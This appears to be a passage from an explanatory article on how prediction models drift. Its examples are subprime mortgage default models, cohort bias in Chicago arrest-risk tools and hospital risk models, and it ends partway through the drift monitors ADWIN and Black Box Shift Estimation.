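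Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted default within 24 months, using 267,511 loans from 1997–2000, which they treated as the period of low securitisation. The main inputs were the borrower's FICO score (a credit score, usually between 500 and 800, with higher scores meaning lower risk), the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) and the interest rate. Other inputs were whether the rate was fixed or adjustable and whether the borrower would pay a penalty for early repayment. The model used separate weights for low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income and assets. They then applied the model to later loans without refitting it.

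| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, as credit scores rose and interest rates fell. The actual rate fell much less, then rose steeply. The actual rate shown for 2006 loans is probably too low, because the records end in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

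The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. The model also became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Rajan and colleagues regressed actual defaults on predicted ones, which corrects the overall level of the forecasts. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the forecasts explain defaults, was about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans, compared with 7% in the fitting period. Correcting for prior shift, which multiplies every borrower's odds by the same factor, would therefore have removed only part of the error.

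In 2002, a developer who tested this kind of model on earlier loans would have had good reason to trust it. For low-documentation loans, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to 1997–1998 data and forecast defaults for 1999, then fitted one to 1997–1999 data and forecast defaults for 2000. Actual default rates were 11.0% and 11.9%, and the forecasts were too low by only 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

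### What lenders stopped finding out

Rajan and colleagues attribute much of the growing error to soft information that was never in the data. A lender learns soft information by interviewing an applicant or examining the file closely, for example that the applicant's job is insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Hard information, such as a credit score, is information an outsider can verify.

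Collecting soft information costs money, but a lender that keeps its loans bears the losses, so it has a reason to check borderline applicants. An investor who buys a loan can't verify what the lender learned and prices the loan from the recorded variables alone. The lender then gains nothing by turning away a bad applicant whose recorded details are good enough. In the paper's formal model, lenders stop checking borderline applicants when the chance of selling the loan is high enough.

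Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Seventy have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other 30, whose jobs are insecure, have a 30% chance. A lender that asks about jobs approves only the 70, so a model fitted to its loans predicts a 5% default rate for applicants with this score and ratio. If the lender stops asking and approves everyone, the default rate rises to 12.5%, a change known as concept drift. The model still forecasts 5% because the approved borrowers look the same on file as before.

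Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an instance of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, a government might see that unemployment was low in the past when inflation was high, and raise inflation to create jobs. Once workers and firms build the expected inflation into wages and prices, the relationship no longer holds. In the mortgage market, the link between credit scores and defaults depended on how carefully lenders screened applicants, and selling the loans changed that screening.

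The default models probably contributed to this change. A shared statistical model lets investors value loans they have never examined, which makes the loans easier to sell. When investors pay according to the model's inputs, lenders have less reason to look at anything else. A default model that helps determine which loans get made can therefore change the default rate at a given credit score. Rajan and colleagues don't measure how much of the change came from the models. Securitisation also grew for other reasons, including strong demand from investors when the US Treasury had stopped issuing 30-year bonds.

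Borrowers might also have responded to the models by inflating their credit scores before applying. An inflated score should drop soon after the loan is made. In a second dataset, Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were concentrated among those with low scores.

Nobody recorded soft information, so the evidence that lenders stopped collecting it is indirect. If lenders know more about borrowers than the file contains, two borrowers with identical files will often pay different interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997, 20% in 2001, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially at low scores. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015),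 the journal version, adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

Low-documentation loans provide another test, because soft information matters more when the loan file contains less. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model for each year using all earlier loans. For loans made in 2001 and 2002, the errors were about the same whether or not borrowers had documented their finances. After that, the error was larger for low-documentation loans than for documented ones, by 1.0 percentage point in 2003, 1.7 in 2004, 4.7 in 2005 and 10.3 in 2006.

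### What models fitted to rising prices could predict

A second explanation is that house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell sharply. A borrower who loses a job has little reason to default while the house is worth more than the debt, because selling or refinancing will pay off the loan. Suppose a buyer borrows $190,000 for a $200,000 house. If prices rise 10%, a sale brings in $220,000 and the lender records an early repayment. If they fall 10%, a sale brings in $180,000, which doesn't cover the debt.

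High loan-to-value ratios look fairly harmless in data from years of rising house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues found in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2009) that highly leveraged loans from 2002 defaulted about as often as other loans from that year, while those from 2006 defaulted much more often than other 2006 loans. Refinancing also made loans look safer in the data. A struggling borrower might refinance several times before defaulting, and each lender except the last would record the loan as repaid.

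Gerardi and colleagues fitted two models to predict default within 12 months, one using 2.0 million loans from 1999–2004 and the other using 1.5 million from 2005–2006. The first model's average predicted default rate was 4.60% for the early loans and 4.55% for the later ones. The second model's was 9.30% and 9.27%. The average prediction depended almost entirely on the period used to fit the model. Borrowers in the later group had more debt relative to the value of their homes, but they also had higher credit scores and lower interest rates.

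These models did not include later changes in house prices. To find out what a forecaster could have predicted from a fall in prices, Gerardi and colleagues fitted other models to data up to the end of 2004, then supplied the actual later prices. A model fitted to national loan records predicted that 9.3% of 2005 loans would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of 2004 loans. The actual increase was far larger than this 18% rise.

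Massachusetts property records went back further and included a slump from 1988 to 1992, when house prices there fell by more than 20%. A model fitted to home purchases from 1990–2004 nevertheless accounted for only about a third of foreclosures among people who bought with subprime loans in 2005. A model fitted to purchases from 2000–2004, when prices were rising fast, accounted for 63%.

The longer record contained both price falls and subprime buyers, but few of those buyers had experienced a large fall. Their estimated foreclosure risk was 3.4 times that of other buyers in the longer record and 5.5 times in the shorter one. The model fitted to the shorter record also assumed a curved relationship between foreclosure and home equity, which is the home's value minus what the owner owes on it. Although almost no owners in that record had negative equity, the curve gave roughly the right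 foreclosure risk for such owners. Gerardi and colleagues note that a linear model could not have done this.

Analysts at investment banks understood fairly well how falling house prices would affect mortgage losses. In August 2005, those at one bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% if house prices fell 5% over its life. Market prices later implied losses of 18.3%. But the analysts called this scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of only 5%. The scenario therefore added 0.85 percentage points to the pool's expected loss, compared with 5.1 points if they had given it a probability of 30%.

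In June 2005, analysts at another bank declined to project losses for home price falls of more than 2.5%, because their data contained "no meaningful home price declines". Mortgage securities had also performed well until then. Standard & Poor's had rated 4,826 of them BBB, a middling grade, between 1978 and 2004. Only 1.2% of these had defaulted, and upgrades outnumbered downgrades by more than five to one.

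### Prices or lenders

Rajan and colleagues tested the role of house prices by adding to their model the actual change in each state's prices over the two years after a loan was made. In the version they refitted each year, this reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans, and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. It made little difference for 2001–2004 loans.

The remaining error can't all be attributed to careless lending. Prices fell more steeply in some towns than state averages show, and a model fitted mostly to rising prices may misestimate the effect of a fall. Gerardi and colleagues, whose own models also fell short, say the cause could be either an unrecorded decline in lending standards or a poor model of how prices affect foreclosures. At the time, no research had separated these two explanations.

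Yearly refitting also makes the errors look smaller than they would have been in practice. The model for 2006 loans used two-year outcomes for 2005 loans, some of which nobody could have known until late 2007.

The cleanest evidence for the lending explanation comes from loans made in 2003 and 2004, because a national index did not show house prices below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. Errors for these loans were already larger when documentation was low, but only by 1.0 and 1.7 points. The gaps were much wider once prices also fell. The errors for 2001 and 2002 loans were no larger for low-documentation borrowers, so they need another explanation, perhaps the 2001 recession.

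House prices therefore seem to explain most of the sudden jump in defaults, while weaker screening explains part of the earlier drift and probably made the later loans more vulnerable. The New Republic's *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?* quotes research on Massachusetts by Gerardi, Shapiro and Willen, who concluded that without the fall in prices there would have been no major foreclosure crisis, whatever the lending standards. Their conclusion can be true even if the models were already failing before the crisis, when the frozen model missed more than half of defaults on 2004 loans.

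Gerardi and colleagues are sceptical that securitisation was a major cause, because most of the uncertainty about losses came from house prices. But they also found signs that the loan files understated the risk of some loans. Loans with a recorded loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80% defaulted substantially more often than loans with slightly higher or lower ratios, apparently because many of these borrowers had taken out a second loan that was missing from the records. Lenders did not charge higher interest rates on these loans to compensate.

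Kiefer and Mayock (2020) challenge the securitisation explanation more directly in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They studied mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016 and found that both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate for loans made outside the period used to fit them. This continued after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They argue that the link between what a lender records at the start and what later happens to the borrower's finances and home value is itself unstable. Their result shows that models can fail without a boom in private securitisation, but it doesn't rule out a loss of soft information before 2007. Lenders also still sold mortgages to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 2008, so they did not keep all their loans.

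### What an analyst could have checked in 2005

An analyst could have found that price falls were missing from the training data, without waiting for any defaults, by counting how many loans had been through a fall of each size. Checking each variable separately would not have been enough, as the Massachusetts result shows. The analyst would also have needed to count subprime buyers in falling markets, and would have found very few. The analyst could then have used the model to estimate losses for an assumed price fall, as the banks' analysts did, but would have needed another source for the probability of that fall.

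To look for a change in how lenders screened applicants, an analyst could have watched the share of loans lenders sold and how closely interest rates followed credit scores, both known as soon as loans are made. Counting loans would not have revealed the change, because approved borrowers could look the same on file before and after. Neither of the two measures is conclusive. For example, interest rates might follow credit scores more closely because the scores have improved. Comparing the model's errors on low- and full-documentation loans is more direct, but the two-year outcomes for 2003 loans were not complete until the end of 2005, after lenders had made that year's loans.

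Older data that includes a slump shows what happens when prices fall, but Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may also include loans made when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mixture of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable, but did little for a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

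## Arrest predictions carried from one birth cohort to the next

A risk assessment instrument uses facts about a person, such as age, family background and earlier arrests, to estimate the chance of a future arrest or conviction. Judges and officials consult these estimates when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Like the subprime default models, the instruments are trained on records of people whose outcomes are already known. Those outcomes can take much longer than two years to observe, because a developer who wants to predict arrests in early adulthood needs records of people who have already passed through it.

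In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. The models greatly overestimated the younger group's chance of arrest, an error the researchers call cohort bias. One of the models still ranked people in the younger group almost as well as those in the older one, whereas the subprime models had also become much worse at ranking borrowers.

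### The fall in arrests

The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began in the mid-1990s with more than 6,200 children in seven age groups, from newborns to 18-year-olds (Sampson, Kirk and Bucci, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). Between 2011 and 2013, researchers reinterviewed a random sample of 1,057 people from four of these groups and later matched them to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The older cohort consists of those who were 9, 12 or 15 when the project started, and the younger cohort consists of the newborns.

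The sociologists Roland Neil and Robert Sampson had already compared these people's arrest records in *The Birth Lottery of History* (2021). Members of the older cohorts were 96% more likely to have been arrested, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021). About 70% of disadvantaged children born in the 1980s had been arrested by their mid-twenties, compared with about a quarter of those born in the mid-1990s. People born in the 1980s with high self-control had about the same arrest rate as people born in the 1990s with low self-control.

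Changes in policing explained about half of the difference between cohorts. Sampson told the Harvard Gazette in *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat. Neil and Sampson attribute the rest to changes in behaviour. They suggest possible reasons, including the revival of some neighbourhoods and the arrival of smartphones and video games, which may have kept young people out of risky situations.

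A model that uses only personal and family characteristics could not have detected this fall. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sorted the participants into three groups with low, medium and high arrest rates. The odds of being in the medium group instead of the low one were 3.0 times higher for the older cohort. Adjusting for self-control, family welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation widened this gap to 4.2 times, and adding 19 more risk factors widened it to 5.1 times. Adjustment would have narrowed the gap if it had arisen because the older cohort grew up with more disadvantages. On those characteristics, the younger cohort looked at no lower risk of arrest than the older one, yet it averaged 0.61 arrests per person between the ages of 17 and 24, compared with 1.16 for the older one.

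### Probabilities and rankings

Montana and colleagues used two sets of inputs to predict whether each person would be arrested at least once between the ages of 17 and 24. The classic set had six: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, the caregiver's marital status and the caregiver's immigrant generation. The full set had 35, adding other psychological, family and neighbourhood measures. They tried each set with four methods: ordinary logistic regression, two versions that shrink the weights to limit overfitting (lasso and ridge), and random forests. All four methods overpredicted arrests in the younger cohort. The main results are for ordinary logistic regression with the classic set and lasso with the full set.

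| Model | Cohort tested | ROC area | Calibration slope | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Older | 0.726 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Classic | Younger | 0.669 | 0.53 | 89% |
| Full | Older | 0.730 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Full | Younger | 0.712 | 0.64 | 56% |

The calibration slope is the slope of a straight line through zero, fitted to the outcomes (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) against the predicted probabilities. If p is a person's predicted probability and y the outcome, the slope is the sum of p × y divided by the sum of p². A well-calibrated model has a slope close to 1. A slope of 0.53 means that actual arrest rates were roughly 0.53 times the forecasts, so the forecasts were about 89% too high (1/0.53 = 1.89). The full model's slope of 0.64 means that its forecasts were about 56% too high (1/0.64 = 1.56).

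For example, a model might give 100 people a 20% chance of arrest and another 100 people a 60% chance. If 10 of the first group and 32 of the second are arrested, the slope is (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 32) / (100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.6²) = 21.2/40 = 0.53. The second group has nine times as much influence as the first, because the formula weights people by the square of their forecast. The slope therefore mostly describes errors among people with high forecasts, who are also the most likely to lose their liberty because of a forecast.

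The ROC area depends only on how a model ranks people, so nearly doubling every forecast would not change it. The full model's area fell by only 0.018, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. An evaluator who checked only the ranking would have concluded that this model had barely deteriorated, although its probabilities were more than 50% too high. The evaluator would have had more warning from the classic model, whose advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, shrank by a quarter.

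Some of that decline may be due to overfitting. Montana and colleagues do not state in the main text whether they calculated the older cohort's scores on people left out of the fitting. If they fitted and tested the model on the same people, the older cohort's scores overstate its accuracy. But overfitting can't explain most of the over-prediction, because a model that has fitted some noise still predicts roughly the right average rate for new people from the same population.

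### Who counts as high risk

Models with similar ROC areas can also rank different people as highest risk. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger cohort twice, once with a model trained on the older cohort and once with a model trained on the younger cohort itself, using cross-validation. They compared the quarter that each model placed at highest risk. Across the eight combinations of inputs and methods, the two lists overlapped by 53% on average. If each model flagged 25 people out of 100, about 13 would be on both lists, compared with about six if the lists were drawn at random. The overlap ranged from 44% for ordinary logistic regression to 64% for lasso, both with the full set of inputs.

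To check whether the choice of method explained this disagreement, Montana and colleagues compared the rankings that different models gave the older cohort. The top quarters of these rankings overlapped by 65% to 98%, and they conclude that cohort bias caused the lower overlap between cohorts. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the models for the older cohort all learned from the same people, whereas the two models in each cross-cohort comparison learned from different people. Models trained on two small samples from a single cohort would also produce somewhat different rankings. The gap between 44% and 64% suggests that noise matters, since lasso differs from ordinary logistic regression mainly in limiting overfitting. A better benchmark would be to split the older cohort at random, train a model on each half, and measure how closely their rankings agree.

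### Why the intercept is not enough

A developer could have repaired the old model by changing its intercept, as with prior shift, if the arrest rate had fallen while the links between risk factors and arrest stayed the same. When Montana and colleagues fitted the classic logistic model separately to each cohort, the intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70. That change alone would multiply everyone's odds of arrest by about 0.4, cutting a 40% forecast to 21%. The intercept therefore accounts for a large part of the error.

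Some of the weights also changed. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older cohort (−0.50) and a higher one in the younger cohort (0.45). The weight on having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68, while the weights on being male and on low self-control barely changed. Three of the ten weights differed between cohorts at the 1% significance level, far more than chance would usually produce. Which weights shifted depended on the inputs, so the immigrant result may not be reliable on its own. Still, Montana and colleagues conclude that the relationships as a whole are unstable and that correcting the intercept would not be enough.

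Their evidence shows that some error would remain after such a correction, but not how large it would be. A direct test would adjust the old model to the younger cohort's arrest rate, then compare its forecasts with those of a model trained on that cohort. Because the full model still ranked people well, this adjustment might have removed much of the error in its probabilities, even if some people remained in the wrong order.

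### Racial groups, high-risk groups and arrest history

Research on bias in these instruments has mostly concerned race, so Montana and colleagues tested whether racial bias could explain the cohort bias. They split the sample into Black participants, Latino participants, and a combined group of white and other participants. The models were well calibrated for all three groups in the older cohort but overpredicted for all three in the younger one, so differences between the groups can't explain the error. In the younger cohort, slopes were between 0.45 and 0.60 for the classic model and between 0.56 and 0.70 for the full model.

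Arrests seem to have fallen among high-risk people too. The models overpredicted arrests for people whose self-control was more than two standard deviations below average, and for the quarter of people with the highest forecasts.

Instruments in use often rely heavily on criminal history, which, unlike childhood poverty, reflects recent policing and behaviour. Montana and colleagues added a variable for any arrest at 17 or 18 and predicted arrest between 19 and 24. The slopes for the younger cohort rose to 0.60 and 0.74, reducing the over-prediction to 67% and 35%. Arrest history probably helps because fewer people in the younger cohort had an early arrest, so the model gave fewer of them high forecasts. Some error remains because the model still applies the older cohort's chances of a later arrest to people with and without a record. Longer arrest histories and a shorter prediction window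 gave similar results.

Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion, made almost no difference to the bias. Adding neighbourhood census data from when participants were 9, 13 and 17 had little effect either.

The most straightforward remedy that Montana and colleagues propose is to update models more often. They note that New York City's tool for predicting whether defendants would miss court dates was from 2003 and did not change until 2020. But prompt updating would not have prevented the error in their main test. The last members of the older cohort passed the age of 24 in 2013, by which time everyone in the younger cohort had turned 17. A developer who waited for complete outcomes would have had a model already out of date for the next group of teenagers. Current arrest rates among 17- and 18-year-olds would have given an earlier warning. Sampson (2026) also argues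 in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* that updating is not enough, and that models should account for how the meaning of each risk factor changes between cohorts.

### How far the result extends

The study covers one city, and everyone in its younger cohort was born within about two years of one another, so it provides a single comparison between periods. The project also lost touch with some participants, as Sampson (2025) acknowledges in *Augmenting, Analyzing, and Archiving Criminal Trajectories in Four Birth Cohorts*, although the researchers used weights to keep the sample representative. Montana and colleagues built their models for the study, and most of their participants were not defendants or prisoners, so the 89% and 56% figures don't measure the error of any instrument a court has used. The researchers recommend repeating the analysis on people with arrest or conviction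 records.

Britain's Ministry of Justice has run a much larger test on people already in the justice system. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) checked the ministry's reoffending tools on 81,258 people in England and Wales who began a community sentence or left custody in the second half of 2018. The main general tool, built on cases from early 2002, predicted that 48.9% would reoffend within two years, and 45.1% did, so its forecast was about 8% too high after 16 years. Its C-index, a version of the ROC area that allows for people who drop out of the follow-up, was 0.736. The forecast error was much smaller than in the Chicago study, which suggests that cohort bias may be less severe in tools based on criminal history and applied to convicted people, though the studies also differ in country, outcome and period.

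Two other British tools underpredicted reoffending. Among men with a history of sexual offences, the tool for offences involving indecent images of children predicted a reoffending rate of about 0.84%, but the actual rate was 1.50%. It still ranked people by risk better overall than any of the other tools, with a C-index of 0.857. The ministry's tool for contact sexual offences missed about half of the reoffending and ranked people less well than earlier research had found. In *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R*, Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) had already found that the reoffending rates predicted by two widely studied tools varied across samples. They remarked that researchers had studied ranking at length but almost never checked the rates. The rates matter when a court decides whether to detain someone before trial, because the highest-risk person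 in a low-risk group may not be dangerous.

Arrests are also an imperfect measure of offending. In the Free Beacon's *Crime and the Criminologists*, a review of Sampson's book on the Chicago cohorts, Charles Fain Lehman accepts that instruments trained on one cohort can give misleading predictions for another. But he objects that when arrests fall across society, each person's chance of arrest falls whether or not anyone behaves differently, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that character drives crime. The objection applies more to Sampson's wider theory than to the instruments, because a forecast of arrest is wrong if arrests have fallen for any reason. The reason matters a great deal, however, if a judge treats the forecast as a measure of dangerousness, because a model could predict arrests perfectly and its forecasts could still reflect a change in policing rather than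 in how people behave.

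## Hospital risk models as patients and death rates changed

Hospitals usually learn whether a forecast was right much sooner than courts do, because most of the outcomes hospitals predict occur within days or weeks. Researchers can therefore track a medical model's errors year by year, and they have developed methods to detect and correct those errors while the model is still in use.

### Gradual drift in heart surgery and kidney injury

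The EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), researchers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients at 128 European centres. The first version added up points for each risk factor and underestimated the risk for high-risk patients, so in 2003 the developers fitted a logistic regression to the same data.

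*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) compared the logistic EuroSCORE's forecasts with hospital deaths in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk of death was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

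The forecasts rose because patients' recorded risk factors worsened. Patients were older on average, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and the share of operations that were bypass grafts alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) repeat one of the original study's explanations, that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate. The same improvements would have lowered the risk of death for any given score.

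The fall in the death rate therefore understates how far the model had drifted. Deaths in 2001 were about three quarters of the forecast number. If that ratio had held in 2011, the death rate would have risen to nearly 6%. Instead it fell by a third, so the risk at a given score had roughly halved. Ageing can't fully explain the higher forecasts, because they also rose within age groups. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found that among UK patients in their seventies, the average EuroSCORE forecast rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while the death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

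The EuroSCORE is a single model, so its history doesn't show whether another kind would have stayed accurate longer. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of model. They fitted each one to 2003 admissions at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during their stay. They then applied the models to the next nine years of admissions without refitting them.

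Areas under the ROC curve stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models overpredicted. Meanwhile, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that still forecast an average of 7.7% would have been 24% too high by the end. The regressions drifted most, overpredicting more over time, while over-prediction by the random forest and the neural network stayed small and stable. Over-prediction grew as the injury rate fell, and the models diverged when the links between patients' characteristics and kidney injury changed.

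A doctoral thesis on the same hospitals, Davis (2017), *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission, except that a ridge regression drifted about as little as the random forest. The models that drifted less were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. This may be because a simple regression can be inaccurate for an uncommon kind of patient with little effect on its average error, until that kind of patient becomes common. A flexible model that fits each group more closely starts with less of this error.

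### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals run within their record systems, scores patients and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, at most one per patient per day, and aligned the weeks by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

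| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 extra alerts a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many.

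Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, although other researchers have since cited this episode as a failure of its performance. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. The alert counts show a sudden change in the model's inputs and a heavier burden on staff, but not whether sepsis had become more common or COVID-19 had made patients without sepsis look septic.

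### Monitors that use known outcomes

At Michigan, nurses noticed the change. A statistical monitor compares recent cases with earlier ones, so it can detect a shift only after some of the affected cases have arrived. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% every week through the week of the first COVID-19 case. A monitor tracking that share would have detected no shift until COVID-19 patients were already in the wards.

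One of the simplest monitors is the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. After i cases with known outcomes, it calculates p, the share the classifier got wrong, and s = √(p(1 − p)/i), the standard error of p. It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developer then retrains the model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

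This works well for a classifier that suddenly makes many more mistakes, but it can miss a large change in the base rate. Suppose the flu clinic uses its autumn fever model as a yes-or-no test that labels every patient with a fever as having flu. In autumn, 9% of patients have flu without a fever and 14% have a fever without flu, so the error rate is 23%. In January, when the flu rate has doubled to 60%, missed cases rise to 18% and false alarms fall to 8%, so the error rate is 26%. The fall in false alarms offsets most of the rise in missed cases. After 1,000 autumn patients, the thresholds are 25.7% for a warning and 27.0% for drift. On average, the warning comes after about 1,500 January patients, and the monitor never declares drift.

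ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà that doesn't average over the whole history. It keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n,

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The constant δ limits false alarms. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks when something does, so the developer doesn't have to guess how far back to look.

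If the clinic feeds its test results into ADWIN with δ = 0.05, the jump from 30% to 60% positive triggers an alarm after about 68 January patients. If it feeds in the classifier's errors instead, 1,000 autumn patients are too few to confirm a rise in the error rate from 23% to 26%, however many January patients follow. What the clinic monitors therefore matters more here than which detector it uses. But the outcome rate can rise while the model stays correct, as in the earlier flu exposure example, so it is not always the right thing to monitor.

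Monitoring the gap between forecasts and outcomes avoids both problems. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used a four-step monitor of this kind in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

1. When a patient's outcome becomes known, slightly adjust a logistic curve that converts the model's forecasts into actual rates. Frequent small adjustments keep the curve close to the experience of recent patients.
2. Compare each forecast with the curve. If the model forecasts 20% and the curve gives 12%, the calibration error is 8 percentage points.
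3. Feed these errors into a one-sided version of ADWIN, which raises an alarm only when they grow.
4. Use the recent patients left in ADWIN's window to test whether to keep the model, change its intercept, or recalibrate it with a straight line or a flexible curve. The test favours the smallest change that improves the forecasts.

Researchers trained random forests on operations performed at Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013 and tracked the models' performance until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The models predicted death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. Without updates, calibration deteriorated for all three outcomes, so random forests are not always as stable as they were in the kidney study. The monitor triggered two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The readmission rate had fallen from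 9.3% to 7.3%. The first alarms came in 2014, a year after the training data, and four of the twelve recalibrations were in 2020.

These updates kept all three models calibrated, but restored the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions only for the readmission model. They also helped some patients more than others. The pneumonia model's accuracy had declined faster for Black patients than for white patients, and the updates improved it for both groups but did not close the gap.

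### How late outcomes delay an alarm

This kind of monitor has to wait for outcomes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues left out operations from the last three months of 2023 because they needed time to see what happened to the patients. Suppose the flu clinic sees 20 patients a day and the flu rate jumps on 1 January. If test results arrive the same day, ADWIN raises the alarm on the fourth day, once it has results for 68 January patients. If each result takes 30 days, the alarm comes on day 34, after the clinic has made about 680 forecasts based on the autumn rate. For the mortgage models, whose outcomes take two years, the alarm would come after two years.

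Hospitals can't safely shorten the wait for 30-day outcomes by counting results as they come in. A hospital learns of a third-day death immediately, but it can't record a 30-day survival until day 30, so the first results from any new group of patients would all be deaths.

Rare outcomes add to the delay. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. At a death rate of 2.8%, that is roughly 3,600 to 7,100 heart operations. The Dutch hospital in *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* recorded 55 deaths among 2,296 patients in 21 months, so it would need more than three years to record 100. By then the risk may have changed again. Hospitals can pool their data to reach 100 deaths sooner, but the pooled average can hide a change at one hospital.

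### Estimating the new rate without outcomes

A hospital can avoid waiting for new patients' outcomes if it assumes a pure prior shift, meaning that the rate of disease has changed but its signs have not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of X-rays for months, then 5% in one week in January. The paper's method, Black Box Shift Estimation, uses such a change to estimate the new rate of disease, and needs only the model's outputs on new patients and its record on old patients whose outcomes are known.

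That record is a confusion matrix, which lists how often the model makes each prediction for each actual outcome. Let y be the actual outcome, ŷ the model's prediction, p a probability in the old period and q one in the new period. If each outcome still produces the same signs, it also produces the same predictions, and so

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The hospital knows p(ŷ | y) from old records and can count q(ŷ) among new patients, so it can solve for q(y).

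In the clinic, the fever test flags 70% of patients with flu and 20% of those without. If q is the new flu rate, the two equations are

share flagged = 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q)

share not flagged = 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q)

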